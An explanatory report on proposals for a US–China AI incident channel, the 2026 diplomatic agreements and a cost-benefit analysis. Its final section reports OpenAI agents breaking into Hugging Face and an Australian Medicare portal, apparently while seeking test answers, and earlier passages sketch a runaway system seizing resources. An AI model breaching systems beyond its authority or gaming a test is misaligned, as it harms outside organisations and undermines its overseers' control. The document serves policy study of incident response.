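# US–China AI risk channels as insurance against shared catastrophe

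## The insurance argument and its premises

Rival governments often keep a standing means of reaching each other in an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Beijing agreed on a telephone line between their presidents in 1998 and another between their armed forces in 2008. In the 2020s some analysts and former officials began to argue that the two countries need something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a link for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In this debate, a channel is any standing arrangement through which two governments communicate, from a secure telephone between presidents to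 a scheduled meeting of engineers.

The argument for a US–China AI channel is much like the argument for fire insurance. A catastrophe is unlikely, but the loss would be enormous and the yearly cost of the channel is small. The argument has four premises.

1. Some AI catastrophes would harm both the United States and China, whichever country they began in.
2. Fast communication between the two governments would make some of these catastrophes less likely or less severe.
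3. The channel must exist before the crisis, because governments cannot build one in the hours or minutes that a crisis leaves them.
4. A channel costs little.

A government that accepts all four premises has reason to open a channel out of self-interest alone, even if it thinks a crisis is unlikely and distrusts its rival. Advocates apply this reasoning to three dangers, and it fits some better than others.

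### Loss of control, biological weapons and unintended war

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developers' or operators' authority in a way they cannot promptly stop. Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, describes a hypothetical case in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), published in the security journal Lawfare. China learns that a laboratory in a third country has trained a highly advanced system, which has begun to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and seek access to critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington may then have only minutes to act together. The scenario seemed remote in 2024, but by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during internal work. These incidents prompted several of the later calls for a channel. In such a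 case, the government on whose territory the system runs could send a message explaining that nobody ordered the intrusion and giving the other side the technical details it needs to block it.

The danger from AI-enabled biological weapons comes chiefly from third parties. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, warned that terrorists could use AI to make "novel bioweapons that evade detection or treatment", and his *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) counted them among the threats that face both countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, likewise wrote of misuse "that neither government can contain alone". Speed matters less for this danger than for the others, because an epidemic unfolds over days and weeks, which is long enough for an embassy to deliver a warning. A channel would help mainly by connecting people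 who understand the warning and by making them willing to give it early, for example when a criminal group has stolen a dangerous model or when police have found a plot.

An AI error could start a war that neither side intended. Ruhl imagines an American drone in the South China Sea that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm, so that the US military wants to tell its Chinese counterpart that the drone's actions are unintended. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds false warnings and unplanned cyber operations as possible triggers. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that governments that distrust each other may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and may retaliate against an accident. A channel is best suited to this danger because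 the other government has the information that would prevent retaliation. However, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

### From leaders' hotlines to technical contact

People now use "AI hotline" loosely for several different instruments. Strictly, a hotline is a dedicated link between leaders or military commanders, kept ready for crises. The American and Chinese foreign ministers announced one for their leaders in April 1998, calling it "a secure presidential phone-link" (quoted in War on the Rocks). Presidents can order a military to stand down or a company to shut off a data centre, but they cannot judge whether a stream of network traffic comes from a runaway program.

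The Defense Telephone Link, a military link dating from 2008, connects officers who know what their own forces are doing, but a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington research group. After the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, they proposed in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* a separate channel for warning the other government of a serious AI incident. They would place it in civilian agencies, confine it to technical facts, and keep it in practice through routine exchanges between emergencies. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response, so a slow decline in a model's performance would not count.

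A regular dialogue meets on a schedule and does not need to act quickly. Trump and Xi agreed to one in September 2026, called the SI Dialogue because the White House now writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where Beijing writes "AI"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two governments' texts side by side. Such meetings are meant to settle in advance what an emergency message would mean. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, lists four tasks for a dialogue: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, establishing notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards.

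The last kind of channel, technical contact, connects the people who test AI systems. The natural participants are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Xiao explains that the other kinds of channel need this one because of an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments hold the power to act in a crisis. A warning achieves little if the official who receives it cannot interpret it. She proposes a modest first step, in which the relevant agencies designate emergency contact points that could grow into something more formal.

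### The case its advocates make

The premises of the insurance argument all appear in writing by Ruhl, Sullivan, Xiao and others, though these three do not use the word "insurance". Ruhl describes a layered defence, in which prevention is one layer and the means of containing an incident are the next. Each premise has been questioned, often by the advocates themselves.

Sullivan used the strongest language on shared harm, calling it "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without engaging each other on the risks. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz made the same point from self-interest in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which recommends an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. They reason that a rogue system that spread chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that Beijing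 probably fears an American laboratory's haste more than anything its own companies might do. That last guess also points to a weakness in the argument, because shared harm need not be equal, and a government that believes the danger comes from its rival may prefer to demand restraint or to bargain. Elmgren and Koh accordingly treat "roughly symmetric risk perception" as the best protection against one side using the channel as leverage in other negotiations.

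The official view in Washington is also that communication would help. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in a speech in November 2026 that the SI Dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a government can only pass on what it knows. Lee and Hedlin point out in their October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that no US federal law specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that in China several agencies share oversight of AI companies. US officials might therefore have no information about an incident to share with Beijing, or might learn of it from the news.

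Advocates agree most closely on the need to build channels early. "We can't afford to wait for the AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis," Ruhl wrote. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) at the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, makes the same claim in the second half of its title, which says that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Sullivan supplies the best evidence for it. In November 2024 Biden and Xi declared that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly any reasonable person would oppose that statement, yet the two governments took more than a year to negotiate it. If agreement on something so obvious takes that long, officials can't be expected to agree on definitions, contact points and procedures in the middle of an emergency.

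However, calls on an existing line may go unanswered. Ruhl concedes that China has a history of ignoring crisis communications, and sees this as a reason to work harder on making their use a habit. Regular meetings have also failed. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a veteran American diplomat recalled that past talks had turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

Elmgren and Koh call a voluntary notification channel "among the lowest-cost instruments available to either government" and say that it "costs little to establish and could prove invaluable when needed". This is the insurance argument, though they don't call it that. Three analysts at the Center for American Progress see "little downside" in serious engagement, but they are discussing talks on slowing AI development, which demand much more of a government than a notification channel does. Even a channel that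 needs little money could have other drawbacks. Elmgren and Koh report the worry that China would ask for concessions in return for taking part, as it has done before. A channel might also make governments feel safer and so take more risks, as critics of seat belts say drivers do.

### A break-even calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how much of the argument rests on each premise. The expected benefit of a channel in one year is

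**yearly benefit = q × h × r × e × L**

where q is the expected number of crises a year of the kind the channel is for, and h is the chance that such a crisis becomes a catastrophe if nobody communicates. The answer rate, r, is the chance that the channel is open and that someone with authority responds in time. The effectiveness, e, is the share by which an answered channel cuts h. L is the loss that a catastrophe would cause.

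The following figures are illustrative; no body of data supports them. Suppose a crisis comes once in twenty years on average (q = 5%), one crisis in five becomes a catastrophe (h = 20%), and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion. Without a channel, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. If the other side answers three times in ten (r = 30%), the channel's expected benefit is $3 billion × e a year, where e is the chance that an answered call prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A channel that costs $20 million a year to run breaks even when e is $20 million ÷ $3 billion, which is about 0.7%, or one in 150.

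Twenty million dollars is a generous allowance for some secure equipment and a staffed desk. CAISI's whole budget is $15 million a year, according to Lee and Hedlin, and its British counterpart's is nearly $90 million.

The result survives a good deal of pessimism about any single figure.

| Assumption changed | Effectiveness needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| One crisis in a hundred years (q = 1%) | 3.3% |
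| One crisis in fifty becomes a catastrophe (h = 2%) | 6.7% |
| One call in twenty answered (r = 5%) | 4% |
| Loss of $100 billion | 6.7% |
| q = 1%, h = 2% and r = 5% together | The channel cannot pay |

With the three pessimistic values combined, even a channel that worked perfectly whenever someone answered would be worth $10 million a year, half of what it costs. The conclusion that a channel is obviously worthwhile therefore depends on inputs that nobody can observe. On the base figures, a catastrophe would occur once a century, which is too rare for any government to learn the value of e by counting cases.

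Multiplying averages assumes that the other side is as likely to answer in a grave crisis as in a mild one. If it is less likely to answer in a grave crisis, the formula overstates the channel's benefit. Suppose half of all crises are grave, with a 38% chance of catastrophe and a 10% answer rate, and the other half are mild, with a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 50% answer rate. The averages are still 20% and 30%, but the benefit falls by 60% because most answered calls come in mild crises. The break-even effectiveness rises to about 1.7%, which is still low, but it would rise further if leaders refused calls when tension was highest.

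The account of the premium is also incomplete. In full, the premium is everything a government gives up to have a channel: money, information, concessions and attention. If an answered channel cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, the base figures make it worth $300 million a year, and a single trade concession could cost more than that. The formula also omits a benefit of the channel, since it counts only messages sent during a crisis. Bessent expects the SI Dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and if better testing prevented some incidents, it would lower q.

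### Self-protection rather than insurance

The comparison with insurance is useful for thinking about small costs and large losses, but it misdescribes what a channel does. Fire insurance compensates the owner after a fire without changing the chance of one. A channel provides no compensation and, if it works at all, makes the catastrophe less likely or smaller.

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) gave economists names for this difference by separating three ways of dealing with a possible loss. Market insurance is a contract under which someone else compensates the victim. Self-insurance is the victim's own effort to reduce the size of the loss, and self-protection is effort to reduce its probability. A message that a drone is malfunctioning, sent before anyone shoots back, is self-protection. A message with the genetic sequence of a pathogen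 that has already escaped is self-insurance, because it helps the other country limit the damage. In the formula above, the two have the same effect, since cutting h or L by a given share reduces the product equally.

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies these categories to whole countries, which usually cannot buy market insurance, and lists active diplomacy among the things that may lower the probability of international tension. Its example is an island that can build dikes against floods and stockpile food for flood years. Higher dikes reduce the amount of food the island must set aside in each dry year to have a given stock when the flood comes. Without dikes, the island floods every second year and must set aside the full stock in the one dry year between floods. With six-foot dikes, it floods every sixth year and must set aside a fifth of the stock in each dry year.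 With fifteen-foot dikes, it floods every eleventh year and must set aside a tenth.

Now suppose that one ministry runs the stockpile, another builds the dikes, and the stockpile replaces everything a flood destroys. The island is then equally well off in wet and dry years, so the dike ministry has no reason to build. Ihori and McGuire show that a country that fails to coordinate insurance and protection in this way, and can insure itself at a fair price, will not protect itself at all. They conclude that governments give too little attention to measures that reduce the chance of war and catastrophe. Their result is a theorem about a model, not a finding from budget data, and its strict form applies only to losses that a stockpile can replace, which excludes nuclear war. It lends some support to the advocates' suspicion that ministries neglect cheap preventive arrangements because the savings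 would appear in someone else's accounts.

The same neglect can arise between countries. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) found that insured people who can contaminate one another each spend too little on prevention when they cannot coordinate, because part of the benefit goes to their neighbours. A government that counts only its own half of a shared trillion-dollar loss would set the break-even effectiveness at 1.3% instead of 0.7%. This difference is hardly enough to change the decision about a $20 million desk, but it could matter for larger outlays.

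Calling a channel insurance also hides a practical difference in incentives. A channel, like ordinary insurance, can create moral hazard, which means taking more risk because one is protected from some of the consequences. Ehrlich and Becker traced moral hazard to the insurer's inability to see how careful the customer is, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains. An insurer that can see this charges careless customers more, but no one can charge a government more for letting its companies or armed forces take greater risks because a channel is available.

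The other difference is that a channel depends on a rival to perform. An insurance company has no quarrel with its customer, and a court will enforce its contract to pay. The rival must answer when relations are at their worst, and Elmgren and Koh's design, like any voluntary one, leaves the rival free to ignore the call.

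## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026

Biden and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The subject then lapsed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. In September they agreed in Washington to add the incident channel, but at the end of November 2026 there was still no public sign that anyone was staffing it.

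### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Geneva meeting lasted a day. Officials from the White House and the State Department spoke for the United States, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry, which US officials had already refused to negotiate. The delegations left without a joint document or a date for another round.

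The talks struggled largely because the Americans hoped to discuss the dangers of advanced systems separately from the contest to build them, while the Chinese treated export controls as part of the same subject. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the process had produced limited results, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the Chinese AI policy newsletter aisafetychina, credits the Geneva meeting with the nuclear statement that followed six months later. But Sullivan says the two governments negotiated that statement for more than a year, so they must have begun before Geneva, and the meeting deserves only part of the credit.

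Biden and Xi made the statement in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and added that their countries should develop military AI prudently. It was a political declaration, with no inspections and no procedure for complaints. It also did not cover the systems that warn of an attack or advise a commander how to respond, so a president could keep full control over the launch decision and still order a launch because of a machine's false warning.

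In articles that the newsletter aisafetychina summarised, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, proposed building on the statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree which uses are off limits. The two governments did not take up that work after Lima. According to the newsletter, they held no formal talks on AI risk between May 2024 and May 2026.

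### The revival in Beijing

Chinese policy experts asked for new talks in the months before the Beijing summit. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Bessent led the American side and dealt with Liao Min, China's vice finance minister, although Washington was still waiting for Beijing to name a formal counterpart. Digital Watch lists the topics under discussion as unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and misuse of powerful open-source tools by non-state actors.

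Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", chiefly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The following week, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it, which gave both governments a concrete example of Bessent's concern.

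Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but the first took place after about eighteen. On Sunday 20 September, he and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. The state news agency Xinhua gave AI one sentence at the end of its short report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

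Finance and trade officials conducted these talks, whereas diplomats and security officials had conducted the ones in Geneva. One advantage is that Bessent and He were already in their eighth round of consultations and had reason to keep meeting whether or not AI was on the agenda. The arrangement also means that AI safety and tariffs are negotiated together, so either side can trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. These officials do not command armed forces or test AI models, so they would have to pass an urgent warning to someone who does.

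### What the two governments promised in September

Xi's visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. Late that night the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the account's three-sentence passage on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry published an eight-point list of agreements on Saturday, which Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes.

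| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it, to exchange views on risks and benefits | The countries agreed to launch it, on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | The countries "agreed to establish" it; no date | The countries will establish it; no date |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", though China "respects the US side's wording" |

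The two accounts agree on almost every substantive point, so neither government can easily deny later that it promised a channel. The only deadline in either text is for the next meeting. The American text describes the dialogue as already existing and the channel as still to come. As the Chinese commerce ministry's remark explains, the officials had already talked about AI in New York, so November would bring the "next" exchange.

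The two governments disagree about what to call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name super intelligence, and the White House reported an agreement to use the term. The Chinese ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The difference would be trivial if both governments had defined an incident. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and in that sense a hospital shutdown caused by an ordinary AI agent would not be an "SI incident". The Trump administration clearly means all advanced AI, but a definition would help an official decide whether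 to send an alert.

Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek trade press, added that the White House had set no date for the channel to start. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that China's statement on the summit was one page long and had little detail. The statement included a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which is separate from the AI channel.

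Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, nevertheless told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He has a point, because Trump and Xi get on well and a channel that depends only on their friendship might not outlast it. But the September texts don't provide the staff or procedures that an institution needs.

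### Shenzhen and the understanding on military AI

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the SI Dialogue, and that the governments expected to compare their ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". According to The Straits Times, he also said the governments had agreed to create the incident channel, which the White House had already announced more than six weeks earlier. He announced no progress in setting it up.

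The presidents met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving a broad version of it, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and a narrow one, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

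The two versions differ widely. A program that picks a target for a single missile is making a military decision, but few people would call the strike a major operation. The narrow version would also require little change from either army, since generals do not currently leave the start of a major operation to a computer. It would not prevent the accidents that advocates of a channel worry about most, such as Ruhl's example of a drone malfunctioning in the South China Sea, where nobody has decided to launch anything. Even the broad version does not define "involved", so an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds would count as involved despite having little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's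 recommendations.

China's account of the meeting does not confirm the understanding. Xinhua, in a report carried by Global Times (2026), said Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military operations. Xi had used almost the same words about human control in Washington two months earlier, so they are poor evidence of a new commitment in Shenzhen. But they do not contradict Bessent, and Xi may have privately agreed to something that Beijing preferred not to publish.

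VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how it would work. The only basis for the understanding so far is one American official's description of a conversation. The 2024 nuclear statement has a firmer basis because both governments announced it.

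### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue met in November. The reports from Shenzhen in The Straits Times, VOA and Global Times cover what the presidents discussed but mention no separate meeting of officials on AI and name no delegates.

The governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange. If so, they kept their promise but left little time for the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had described nine days earlier. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House's deadline seemed to point to the Shenzhen summit, but ABC News had understood the Chinese statement to mean a dialogue specifically about AI. Officials may also have held such a meeting without announcing it, or missed the deadline.

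The silence is some evidence against an unannounced session, because China publicises comparable meetings. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) relays a Chinese defence ministry report that officers from the two armed forces met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for a meeting in 2027. The commerce ministry had also disclosed September's AI talks within four days. Still, governments sometimes keep early technical meetings quiet, and Chinese officials might have been reluctant to publicise this one because the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, over Beijing's objections, three days before the Shenzhen summit.

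The channel itself had probably not opened by the end of November. Bessent spoke of it on 10 November as something the countries had agreed to establish, and the accounts of Shenzhen contain no announcement of its launch. The next obvious occasion for one was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) expected Trump and Xi to meet again. (NCUSCR is the National Committee on US-China Relations, where Bessent had given his speech.)

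Whenever it opens, its usefulness will depend on matters that the September texts leave blank:

- **Staff:** which office in each capital receives an alert, and whether anyone is there at night.
- **Threshold:** how serious an incident must be before a government reports it.
- **Content:** what an alert must include, such as the model involved, the systems affected and the steps under way to stop it.
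- **Reply:** whether the government that receives an alert must answer, and how soon.

The break-even calculation in the previous section assumed an answer rate of 30%. Nobody can yet replace that guess with an estimate for this channel, because the rate depends largely on the first and last items on the list. The threshold for sending an alert matters almost as much. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts than Chan's, which would give the staff regular practice but require each government to admit more often that its companies had lost control of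 something.

Triolo added that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin had pointed out that US federal law lacked such a requirement.

### What each side wants

Bessent's stated purpose for the talks has changed over time. In May he spoke mainly of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. By the September summit he had added protocols for autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak, and in November he put more weight on avoiding misunderstandings and on testing models before release. An incident channel suits the later aims better than the first. Either government can use it to warn the other that an agent has escaped, but it cannot stop a terrorist from downloading a model that its developer has already published. Preventing that would require limits on what companies release,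 which is a much larger request.

Trump does not want limits on AI. Before the Washington summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He claimed that China held the same position. At the APEC summit, VOA reports, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", while admitting that "we have to watch it". A channel fits these views because it lets him watch the technology without restraining any American company.

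Xi asks for more, at least in public. He told Trump in Washington that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, said that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, and called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that cooperation should extend to science and AI, and objected to defining security too broadly, according to *Trung Quốc* (Minh Phương, 2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report. Beijing thus presents the dialogue as a step towards wider cooperation and global rules, but Trump has rejected global rules outright.

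Chinese scholars have spelled out the conditions behind Wang's objection. They do not speak for the government, but aisafetychina believes they help shape the debate in Beijing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out three conditions in May. She wants reciprocity, so that both sides share incident reports and testing methods and China does not have to accept standards written by Washington alone. She would limit the talks to serious dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. She also insists that the two countries must not shut developing countries out of AI governance.

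Cai also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. That condition could conflict with Bessent's original aim of keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-source models and anyone can download them. If American officials used the dialogue to press for limits on such releases, Chinese officials might well see this as an attempt to hold back their country's industry in the name of safety. An incident channel avoids this dispute as long as it carries only warnings.

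Sun, the Tsinghua researcher, recommended discussing contentious subjects such as American chip exports in separate meetings, to improve the atmosphere. This would keep the dispute that helped to spoil the Geneva talks out of the AI dialogue, but it is hard to do when the officials responsible for that dialogue are also negotiating over trade.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reason to suspect that a proposal for restraint is meant to give the other an advantage. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA.

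The record since 2023 mostly supports McGuire. The two governments spent more than a year on one statement about nuclear weapons, and their first AI talks under Trump came months later than Bessent had predicted. But the record also reflects what particular leaders wanted. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI where it was, so the modest result does not show what a president who wanted more could have obtained. McGuire's limit also does not explain why the channel lacks a published contact point or a threshold. Both governments have already accepted the principle, and naming an office to take calls would not slow down either country's AI companies.

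## The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 as a test

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of what an incident channel would have to handle. In June, an agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. In July, a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither incident involved the Chinese government, but both left a record of who knew what and when, so it is possible to work out how much sooner a channel could have delivered a warning.

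### Two notification timelines

The campaign against Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July and included about two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to Hugging Face's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills at the time, and OpenAI (2026) believes the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the attack ended two days after it was detected, so the company probably noticed it on about 11 July.

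Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not identify its owner. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI took longer to learn that the agents were its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), is based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack, apparently unaware of its own part in it. On 19 July it traced suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that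 the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The Medicare case moved much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. An agent researching medical spending entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of its agents' past activity. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

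Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, and the public on 24 September. The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

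### Where the delays arose

Five steps have to happen before a warning from one government can do any good in another country. The table shows how long each step took in 2026, if it happened.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Could a channel shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company detects the incident | 10 days from the agents' first recorded action | Up to 54 days | Only if a question from the victim's side prompts a search |
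| The company tells its government | Not mentioned in OpenAI's July statement | OpenAI waited at least 29 days, then wrote to the Australian agency directly | No |
| The government judges severity | Not needed, as the victim was American | Bypassed | Only through definitions agreed beforehand |
| It alerts the other government | Not needed | Bypassed; OpenAI's email took its place | Yes |
| The other side acts | Hugging Face had already stopped the attack | 5 days to take the portal offline, 9 to tell the prime minister's office | Partly |

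In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the call to the prime minister's office came nine days later. Even a perfect channel, with an official who informed the leadership at once, would have eliminated only those last nine days of delay. At Hugging Face, it would not have helped during the attack, because OpenAI traced the activity six days after the attack had ended.

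Detection is slow because companies run enormous numbers of agents and cannot watch them all closely. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, 40 days of searching cost as much as a year of the $20 million channel in the break-even calculation. Better methods may shorten the delay. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a framework they presented in China in April. It applies the intelligence agencies' practice of watching for early warning signs to loss of control, but the companies that run the agents would still have to adopt it.

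After finding the Medicare breach, OpenAI waited to report it because it wanted to understand the facts first. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that this had been a mistake and that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He is probably right, but early alerts do contain errors. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) recounts how Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack, the datasets and, on 30 July, the role of outside organisations. Such corrections are routine between friendly companies, but a corrected alert between Washington and Beijing could look like a changed story, so the two governments would need to agree in advance that first alerts are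 provisional.

Nobody in Washington had to judge the severity of either incident for a foreign government, and it is unclear who would have. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or pairs of bodies with some role in governing advanced AI, from CAISI to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or for discussing their risks with China. Responsibility is similarly divided in Beijing.

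Services Australia had a simpler task and was still slow to share the news. On 19 September a minister's aide asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute and suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. American and Chinese officials would have more reason to worry about publicity. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

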